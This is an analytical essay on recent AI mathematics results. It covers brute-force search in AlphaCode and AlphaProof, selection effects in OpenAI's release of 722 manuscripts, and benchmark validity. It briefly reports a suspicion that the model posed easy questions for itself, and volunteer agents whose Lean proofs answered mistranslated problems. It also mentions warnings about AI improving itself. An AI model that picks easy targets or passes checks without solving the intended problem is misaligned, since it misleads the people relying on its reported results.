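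If the proof turns out to use only familiar techniques, mathematicians will still have learned that those techniques can prove more than they had thought. That would be worth knowing, though many of them hoped for something else.

Buzzard had been much less interested when Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which he held a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to do it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thought the result taught people nothing about mathematics. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so mathematicians already had both the answer and an explanation, which they lacked for the Riemann hypothesis.

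### The four-colour theorem

A computer-assisted proof had already left mathematicians unsatisfied fifty years earlier. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it using more than 1,000 hours of computer time.

They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer checked that a four-colouring of some smaller map could always be turned into a four-colouring of this one. Every smaller map would have a four-colouring, so this one would too, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore no map needs five colours.

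Nobody could realistically check the computer's part by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant accepting a kind of experiment as part of a proof. The mathematician William Thurston, whose 1994 essay Tao quotes, thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and a massive computation did not help them. He thought it had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true.

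Mathematicians in 1976 could follow Appel and Haken's strategy but had to trust a program for the details. In November 2026, by contrast, they had excellent grounds to trust the details of the Riemann proof, but few could yet describe its strategy.

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas improved the four-colour proof by reducing the list to 633 arrangements, and they found a faster way to colour maps. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had completed a formal proof, which dealt with Tymoczko's concern far better than with Thurston's. Other people can evidently build on an ugly first proof, but making it shorter or more certain does not necessarily make it illuminating.

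### What a bare answer is worth

Some mathematicians thought Alpöge should have waited. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature that the release was "garbled" and that a readable account should have come first. Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagreed with Conrad. He too tells students that understanding is the goal, but he thought Conrad's objection belonged to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now that a proof can exist without that understanding, Calegari saw no sense in discarding it because the understanding was missing. He wrote that "now the work on RH can begin", since everybody could try to read the proof once it was public.

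A reader of Calegari's blog pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians accept even though, the reader said, nobody understands the whole proof. The comparison only partly helps Calegari's case, because people wrote the many papers that make up the proof and could explain their own parts.

A true answer can also be useful before anyone understands why it is true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". One of them, Schoenfeld's limit on the error, now holds without that condition, and people can use it without following Claude's argument.

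Alpöge's proof also covers a wider version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers, but mathematicians could guarantee its answers only by assuming this wider version. The proof removes that assumption, so at most about 106,000 trials are now enough to establish with certainty whether a 100-digit number is prime. Few programmers will notice the change, because they already use faster tests with a negligible chance of error.

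The value of an answer without an explanation therefore depends a great deal on how much other work relies on it. A yes to the Riemann hypothesis would complete many other proofs at once. If nobody had built anything on a conjecture, a yes might add only one more known fact. Even then it could save people effort, just as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture spared them from trying to prove it.

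But mathematicians value the ideas in a proof as well as its truth. Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's, has a 940-page manuscript that attempts the Riemann hypothesis by a different route. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Masullo himself said it was far from ready, and Calegari doubted that it would succeed. Yet Calegari said that Masullo would deserve praise if he finished, or if his ideas led to a new proof. The theorem would already have been proved, so the praise would have to be for the ideas.

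People have also begun to build on machine results, which is some evidence that these results enter the shared body of knowledge. Alpöge recognised a version of Sergei Stepanov's technique in an argument released by OpenAI. Stepanov had used the technique on a related problem, and the Riemann proof derives from it. In this case, the digestion that Tao considered slow took only weeks, at least for one expert helped by a powerful model.

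### Noticing in time

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that one can identify AGI by its effects only afterwards. That may be enough for historians, but effects are a poor guide for governments and companies that have to prepare in advance.

Yates expected the Riemann proof to change few people's lives, at least at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, nevertheless treated it as a warning. He said that for three decades people had named this problem as the sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI itself. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

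Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, the Manhattan Project, had a milestone of this kind before the bomb. On 2 December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. It produced about half a watt, and the public did not know about it. Its immediate effects were trivial, but the physicists were right to think it momentous.

An early sign is useful only if it tends to come before the thing people fear. Physicists had a well-tested theory that connected the chain reaction to the bomb, but nobody has a theory that connects a proof in number theory to the rest of what AI might do. Understanding AI raised the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

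Narayanan and Kapoor made one exception to their argument, for the possibility that AI might come to improve itself in an accelerating loop. They thought this could have some abrupt effects even if most adoption stayed slow, and they wanted early-warning systems for it. Lifland and his colleagues made one attempt at such a warning when they calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure measures a speedup inside a single company, which could go on for some time before anyone saw it in the economy.

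## How much of a result is brute-force search

Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything with a definite test of success. Whether he is right depends partly on how much of the work was search. A system that relies on brute force needs such a test, but the test matters much less if the system rarely produces a bad candidate. Critics have called machine results brute force since Deep Blue, but they seldom say how many candidates would be too many. For a few systems, the builders published enough figures to check this criticism.

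### How AlphaCode wrote programs

In one programming-contest problem, a program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether a person typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. For example, typing "ababa" produces "ba" if the person presses Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters. The problem comes with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, but the judges keep other tests hidden.

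DeepMind's AlphaCode dealt with such problems in four steps, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*:

1. A language model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt made the programs more varied.
2. The system ran every program on the examples and discarded those that gave wrong outputs. This removed about 99% of them, though tens of thousands could remain. For about one problem in ten, no program passed.
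3. A second model made up further inputs. Nobody had the correct outputs for these, but the system could still run the remaining programs on them and group the ones that agreed.
4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten submissions. This order worked best, perhaps because correct programs behave alike while wrong ones go wrong in many different ways.

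DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the contest platform, said in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) that the results exceeded his expectations. He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm.

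Li and colleagues also measured how the score changed with the number of programs. These are the results of their best system on a separate set of problems, with ten submissions allowed for each:

| Programs written per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% |

AlphaCode relied on search, generating many candidate programs for each problem, but the last thousandfold increase in the number of programs raised the share of problems it solved by only 13 percentage points. With a thousandth as many programs, it solved about three-fifths as many problems.

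### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model writes a correct program once in a million tries on average, it has a 9.5% chance of writing at least one in 100,000 tries, a 63% chance in a million, and a 95% chance in three million.

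For a single problem, the chance of success rises steeply once the number of tries approaches 1/*p*. The scores in the table rise slowly because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Each tenfold increase in tries lets the model solve another batch of problems, those on which it succeeds about a tenth as often. Li and colleagues found that each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of programs again, which soon takes too much computing. They also found that larger models gained more from each multiplication, so a better model could reach the same score with exponentially fewer programs.

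The formula leaves out two difficulties. Tries are rarely independent, since a model that misreads a problem once may misread it the same way a thousand times. And a correct answer is useless if nobody can pick it out from the wrong ones, which is why AlphaCode needed its second, third and fourth steps.

### Davis's forecast

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Ernest Davis (2022) called the system an astonishing accomplishment but saw in it a good deal of "monkeys typing Hamlet". He wrote that DeepMind had trained AlphaCode to guess remarkably well, but that it still needed a lot of guesses to solve a problem.

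By a rough calculation, a monkey typing 300 characters at random on a keyboard with 50 keys can produce about 10⁵¹⁰ different texts. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of those were correct programs, it would need about 10⁴¹⁰ tries on average to type one. AlphaCode often needed a million or fewer, so nearly all of the narrowing down came from its training rather than from search. A good human programmer, however, may need only a few drafts.

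Davis was more concerned about longer programs. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems with solutions of about 20 lines. He thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with length, in which case a 200-line program, a standard assignment for second-year students, might well require 10⁶⁰. One can get this figure by treating the program as ten 20-line pieces, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so that all ten are right once in (10⁶)¹⁰ tries. Davis said nobody could be sure without an experiment.

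Later systems write far longer programs with far fewer tries. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaCode 2 (2023) needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of systems that write programs, notes that AlphaCode 2 used a more sophisticated model, Gemini. By the end of 2025 the best models could fix most of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and in 2026 Claude agents wrote all 13 million lines of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

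Two changes explain why the forecast failed. The first is that models became much better at each piece. If the chance of getting a 20-line piece right rises from one in a million to 90%, all ten pieces are right 35% of the time, and getting a fully correct result takes about three tries on average.

Newer systems can also test a program while they are still writing it. Suppose a program has ten pieces, and each try at a piece still has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the system can confirm that one piece works before it starts the next, it needs about a million tries per piece, or ten million in all, instead of the 10⁶⁰ needed to get all ten right at once. A coding agent benefits from this when it runs an unfinished program, reads the error message and corrects the faulty line.

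Davis's extrapolation was reasonable for a system that writes each program in one go and never improves. His other objection, that AlphaCode depended on the example inputs and outputs, has held up better. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 if the organisers left out the examples, while most human contestants would only have to work a little harder.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

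In mathematics, Lean can check candidate proofs, much as the examples were used to check AlphaCode's programs. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean. If it could not prove a problem, it generated variations, trained on those it proved, and tried again. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry.

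AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 points. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds for its problem, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI didn't think the extra time mattered much, because engineers can usually make a system faster once it works. He was more interested in how AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant could solve.

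Problem 6 concerns functions on the fractions. For any two fractions *x* and *y*, at least one of two equations must hold:

- *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*
- *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*)

Contestants had to show that such functions must also satisfy a further condition. A person would usually begin by proving something general, such as that *f* never takes the same value twice, and build on that. AlphaProof instead repeatedly applied the given property to particular expressions. Each application leaves two possibilities, so the argument splits into cases, which AlphaProof worked through one by one. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looked like AlphaProof's.

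Burnham called this a very brute-force solution and suspected that working through cases would not lead anywhere in most interesting mathematics. It also failed on the two combinatorics problems, which did not seem to have brute-force solutions.

His criticism is about the proof, whereas Davis's was about the search that produced the programs. A machine can try a million ideas before finding a short, elegant proof, or produce a long, tedious one without searching first. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem required checking nearly 2,000 cases, but Appel and Haken had to think hard to reduce the problem to those cases.

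### An old method for geometry

A mechanical solution need not involve much search either. In the late 1970s the Chinese mathematician Wu Wenjun developed a method for proving geometry theorems. It gives every point coordinates and turns the theorem's assumptions and conclusion into polynomial equations. Routine algebra then shows whether the conclusion follows.

In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues tried Wu's method on 30 olympiad geometry problems that DeepMind had used to test the first version of AlphaGeometry, which had solved 25 of them. The old method solved 15 on its own. Combined with other long-established techniques, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem.

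This is good evidence for discounting the geometry results, because it shows that a narrow method can solve most of the test. But the reason for discounting them has little to do with brute force, since Wu's method calculates an answer instead of guessing. Epoch AI noted before the 2025 contest that language models often solve geometry problems in a similar way. They convert the figure to coordinates and work through pages of equations, which takes most people too long in an exam.

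### What an answer costs

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests with coloured grids, publishes the cost per puzzle next to each system's score. Chollet's formula for intelligence leaves out computation, and reporting the cost partly makes up for this. If two systems both solve 80% of the puzzles but one costs a thousand times as much per puzzle, the more expensive one probably relies much more on search or very long reasoning.

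OpenAI's o3 made the practice seem necessary. In December 2024 a preview of the model scored 75.7% on the first version of the test with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computation. As with AlphaCode, a huge increase in search produced a modest improvement. ARC Prize later estimated that the more expensive setting had cost about $4,500 per puzzle.

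A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at less than $12 per puzzle. On the harder second version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026 at about $14 per puzzle. If "brute force" only means expensive, a result can stop counting as brute force within a year.

Cost is a useful measure because it includes everything the system did, but for the same reason it doesn't show how much of that work was search. A thousand short guesses may cost as much as one long line of reasoning. Prices also depend on the hardware and on how much profit a company wants to make.

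### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Claude Fable, Anthropic's latest model at the time, had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller set out in 1939, is about polynomial rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One such rule replaces (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + *y*², *y*). This rule can distort a shape but leaves its area unchanged. It can be reversed by another polynomial rule, which replaces (*x*, *y*) with (*x* − *y*², *y*).

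The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches areas or volumes near each point. The conjecture states that if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, some polynomial rule reverses the original. A single rule that meets the condition but cannot be reversed in this way is enough to disprove it. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check such a rule, even if finding it took 87 years.

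The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reported that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg considered the result a significant achievement for AI in mathematics, but that it had not changed his view of what AI can do. He said that a single counterexample, unlike a proof, "tells us essentially nothing". There are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can.

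Blumberg was right that a counterexample of this kind suits a machine, because it is hard to find and easy to check. But no machine can check all the polynomials. Even with degree at most six and every coefficient −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10¹²⁰ rules made of three polynomials in three variables. Mathematicians have also had computers for most of the time since 1939, so if simple enumeration were enough, somebody would probably have found a counterexample earlier. Claude must have had some guidance about where to look, though the counterexample alone does not show how much.

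Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney thought the result did teach mathematicians something. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), he said it showed that people had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, and that they understood it quickly. He contrasted it with a result on Hadamard matrices a month later, which he said was a huge advance but gave no hint of how it had come about.

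If AI were succeeding mainly by searching for counterexamples, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) examined the 300 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on these problems and a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the results that OpenAI released in October.

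These counts are strong evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly on problems that a single example can settle. They are weaker evidence about brute force, because a general proof can also come from heavy search, as AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 shows, and some counterexamples take a lot of theory to construct.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI says it completely solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them.

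Someone who hears only about the successes may greatly overestimate how reliable the model is. If it had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem, it would have a 62% chance of solving at least one out of ten, and would almost certainly solve at least one out of a hundred. A company could try a hundred problems, announce the most famous one it solved, and give the impression that its model could have solved any of them.

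Selection of this kind cannot produce a correct proof where there was none. A program that typed at random would solve none of the 4,000 problems. A 9% success rate on problems that specialists had failed to solve is extraordinary, but it is different from being able to solve any problem someone names. The rate also depends on how the company chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% that OpenAI had reported for an earlier set.

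Even the 9% is approximate, because the model may have solved other problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that several mathematicians suggested the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specialised or went against what experts believed. If so, it might have chosen questions it was likely to answer.

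Failures also raise the cost of each result. OpenAI said that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost of a result would be about eleven times as high, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. In August, OpenAI had given a similar figure of about $2,000 for finding its ten solutions. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that this left out any failed attempts. Noam Brown confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success.

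A large number of attempts also makes errors more likely to get through. Suppose a model solves 372 of 4,000 problems and wrongly marks 1% of the rest as solved. About 36 of its claimed solutions, or one in eleven, will be false. One day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thought OpenAI should have begun with the manuscripts that Lean had verified. Only 42% of the main results had a Lean proof at the time.

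Three withdrawals is a small number for a release of this size, but mathematicians had not yet read most of it. The withdrawals are more relevant to the need for checking than to whether the model used brute force.

### Problems chosen in advance

The simplest way to guard against selection is to fix the list of problems before anyone knows which ones a machine can solve. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) proposes counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as David Hilbert's and Stephen Smale's, though it calls this a crude measure. Smale's 1998 list included the Jacobian conjecture. Epoch AI's *open problems* is a newer collection in which each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions.

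djbinder used past papers to make a list, ranking open problems by how often mathematicians mention them. Out of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. A company can't produce that result by trying thousands of obscure problems and reporting the few that turn out to be easy.

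The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to explain by selection. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, with earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test decades in advance. That still leaves open how many approaches Alpöge and Claude tried before one worked.

### Four separate measurements

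Much of the disagreement about brute force arises because people use the term for four different things: the number of tries, the total computation, the dependence on a checker and the quality of the candidates. A result can rank high on one and low on another.

According to topontiki.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βρίσκει λύσεις που οι μαθηματικοί αναζητούσαν επί αιώνες* (2026), OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which adds up to about 100 years of work by a single agent. Because the agents worked together, the formula for repeated independent tries does not apply. Most of the October results took far less computation. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes that OpenAI mostly used a single prompt for each problem, although a model may consider and reject many ideas while answering.

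How much a system relies on a checker to find its results depends on when the checking happens. AlphaCode ran tests and AlphaProof used Lean as part of the search, and neither system could have done without them. In August, OpenAI's model translated its ten arguments into Lean only after it had found them, so Lean gave other people a reason to trust the arguments but hadn't helped the model find them. The model may still have spent much of its effort checking its own reasoning in prose.

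A checker can also accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem, and extensive search makes this more likely to matter. At the end of November an 18-year-old student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers set their own AI agents to work on open problems. Within days it listed 2,616 as solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reported that some of the proofs were valid in Lean but answered mistranslated questions. An agent that tries thousands of questions will tend to solve the mistranslated ones, because these are often easier to prove.

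The quality of the candidates is the hardest to measure because outsiders usually see only the successful ones. Mathematicians who read the October manuscripts reached very different conclusions. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and called both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Both may be right, since Sauer was judging the ideas and Bauerschmidt the writing, but neither could see the candidates the model had rejected.

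### What companies would have to disclose

OpenAI disclosed more in October than it had before, including the number of problems it had tried and the average computation for each result. But it released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, and it did not identify the problems the model had failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that OpenAI should identify them, because "that is how open science works" (in Infobae's translation).

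A list of the problems the model failed to solve would show whether it succeeded across a field or only on problems of a certain kind. To judge whether it relied on brute force, outsiders would also need to know how many separate attempts it made at each problem, what they cost in total, and whether it received feedback from Lean during the search. A random sample of the failed attempts would also help. If most were sensible approaches that failed at a difficult step, the model would be doing something different from AlphaCode, which had to discard 99 of every 100 programs.

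Companies could also run an older model on the same problems with the same budget. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* made this point about the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. A mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Without this comparison, readers can't tell whether a new result came from a better model, a wider search, or somebody finally asking the question.

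In August, Alpöge gave Claude Fable the ten problems that OpenAI's new model had solved. Fable solved five within a day, using a generic prompt and no internet access. This suggests that the new model was a smaller advance than the announcement implied. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because Alpöge already knew that an AI could solve all ten, whereas OpenAI had to find them among others that its model failed to solve. A fair test would give both models every problem OpenAI tried.

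The most useful figures would be the shares of problems solved on the first attempt and within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If most of the 372 results took thousands of attempts, the criticism that they came from brute force would be largely justified. It would not apply to results that came on the first attempt, at least if brute force means many separate tries.

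## Whether gains on hard tests carry over to other work

A model that solves a famous problem on its first attempt may still be good at little else. People who treat such a result as a sign of general capability assume that the skill carries over to other tasks. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing many models across many benchmarks, and by training a model in one subject and testing it in others.

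### What a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a teacher reads out a spelling test to a pupil with poor hearing. A low mark may reflect the pupil's hearing more than their spelling, so the test has low construct validity for this pupil.

AI benchmarks raise the same problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, pointed out that people care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to work out their taxes or teach their children. They don't really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

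Many benchmark makers offer no evidence on whether gains on their tests carry over to other work. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* (2025). Zhu reports in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that only 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests for comparing models. Branford and Kraft report in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that more than half relied on a disputed definition of the ability being tested or gave no definition.

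Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argued that a score is always an inference about ability, even when people report it as a measurement. One way to make the inference explicit is to list the skills that each question requires. Calculating 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a correct answer suggests that the solver can do both. Other questions can be solved with any one of several skills. When the gold-medal models of 2025 used algebra in place of an insight, their solutions were correct but were not evidence of the skill that the problem would have tested in a person.

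### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. Researchers now apply the same method to AI models' test scores.

The method starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps to predict the other in this way. Suppose that many models take tests in mathematics, programming and law, with these invented correlations:

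| | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Programming | | 0.56 |

Suppose a single factor accounts for the correlations among all three tests. Each test's correlation with that factor is called its loading, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for law fit the table exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics but 49% for law.

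Suppose the models also take an accounting test with a loading of 0.6. If the general factor were the only link between accounting and law, their correlation would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the actual correlation is 0.80, something else must also connect the two tests, and a researcher might add a second factor for office work.

Extra factors nearly always improve the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor from random data.

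A general factor describes how scores vary among the models in a sample, so it does not show that any of those models contains a single mechanism responsible for all its scores.

### One large factor

Zhu analysed a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks, including a version of TerminalBench, as economic because they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks using software tools. The other eight covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

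Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first carried 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between configurations on this factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, as the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

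The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu had chosen a rule for counting factors before seeing the data, and that rule left only the general factor. Zhu then tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in that score, and three factors accounted for 81%. Three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks better. This advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the economic scores less well.

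The results are compatible, because a second ability can improve predictions slightly and still be too weak to distinguish from chance among 96 configurations. But the 77% does not show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones, because the eleven benchmarks used in each case included the other three economic ones. Zhu acknowledged that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

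Kearns found a similar pattern in an earlier group of models whose sizes are public. Scores on 19 kinds of task had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

In the analysis Kearns preferred, this factor split into two of similar importance (41% and 36%). He presented the split as a benefit of separating a model's size from its abilities, but he got nearly the same split when he left size out and only changed the scale of the scores. The change of scale was therefore probably the main cause.

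Zhu cites other studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. Researchers agree much more on the large first factor than on the number of other factors.

### Tests with different names

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether benchmarks with different names measure different abilities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "reasoning" or "knowledge". If the labels correspond to separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. Among the capability labels, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

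A single ability score for each model predicted its answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions almost as well as two separate scores did.

In some cases, how benchmarks ranked models depended more on how answers were marked than on the subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). A shared marking method predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Benchmarks that use another language model to mark free-form answers mostly grouped together, apart from the others.

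The BBQ benchmark, which is meant to detect social bias, shows how a test can measure something other than what its makers intended. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

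These findings weaken the claim that a high score on a "reasoning" test shows reasoning in particular, but they do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, and doing so might have revealed smaller differences between abilities.

### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

Shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age, so teaching a child to read better would not make their feet grow.

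Scores on two AI benchmarks can be correlated because a developer improved both skills at once, even if gains in one don't carry over to the other. Suppose a company releases a model each year and buys better training data in both mathematics and law. Its models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in law, a perfect correlation. If the company then trains the third model for an extra month on mathematics alone, its law score might rise, stay at 70 or fall. We can't tell which from the earlier scores, because the company had always improved both subjects together.

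Zhu could not separate the effect of a newer model from the effects of the other changes that come with it, such as better data and more computation. Comparing models released at about the same time solves part of the problem, but it does not account for differences in how much each company spent.

The general factor still helps predict test scores. If companies keep training their models in broadly the same way, a new model that scores high on eleven tests will probably do well on the twelfth. The prediction is least reliable when a company has prepared a model for one particular test, which is what critics suspect when a model reaches a milestone.

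### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether one skill improves another, researchers have to train a model on the first and test it on the second. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved similarly in other areas. But the models differed in size, data and design, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

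They took a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics questions in different ways. One copy learned by imitation, from correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement: it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Type of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
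|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation more than halved its average score on tasks that need little reasoning. The copy trained by reinforcement improved on all three types of task.

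One planning test accounts for much of the improvement in other reasoning. The score on it rose from 10.7% to 68.6% after imitation training and to 65.4% after reinforcement training. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6% to only 37.5% after imitation and to 46.2% after reinforcement. The starting model had little preparation for answering questions, so part of any improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

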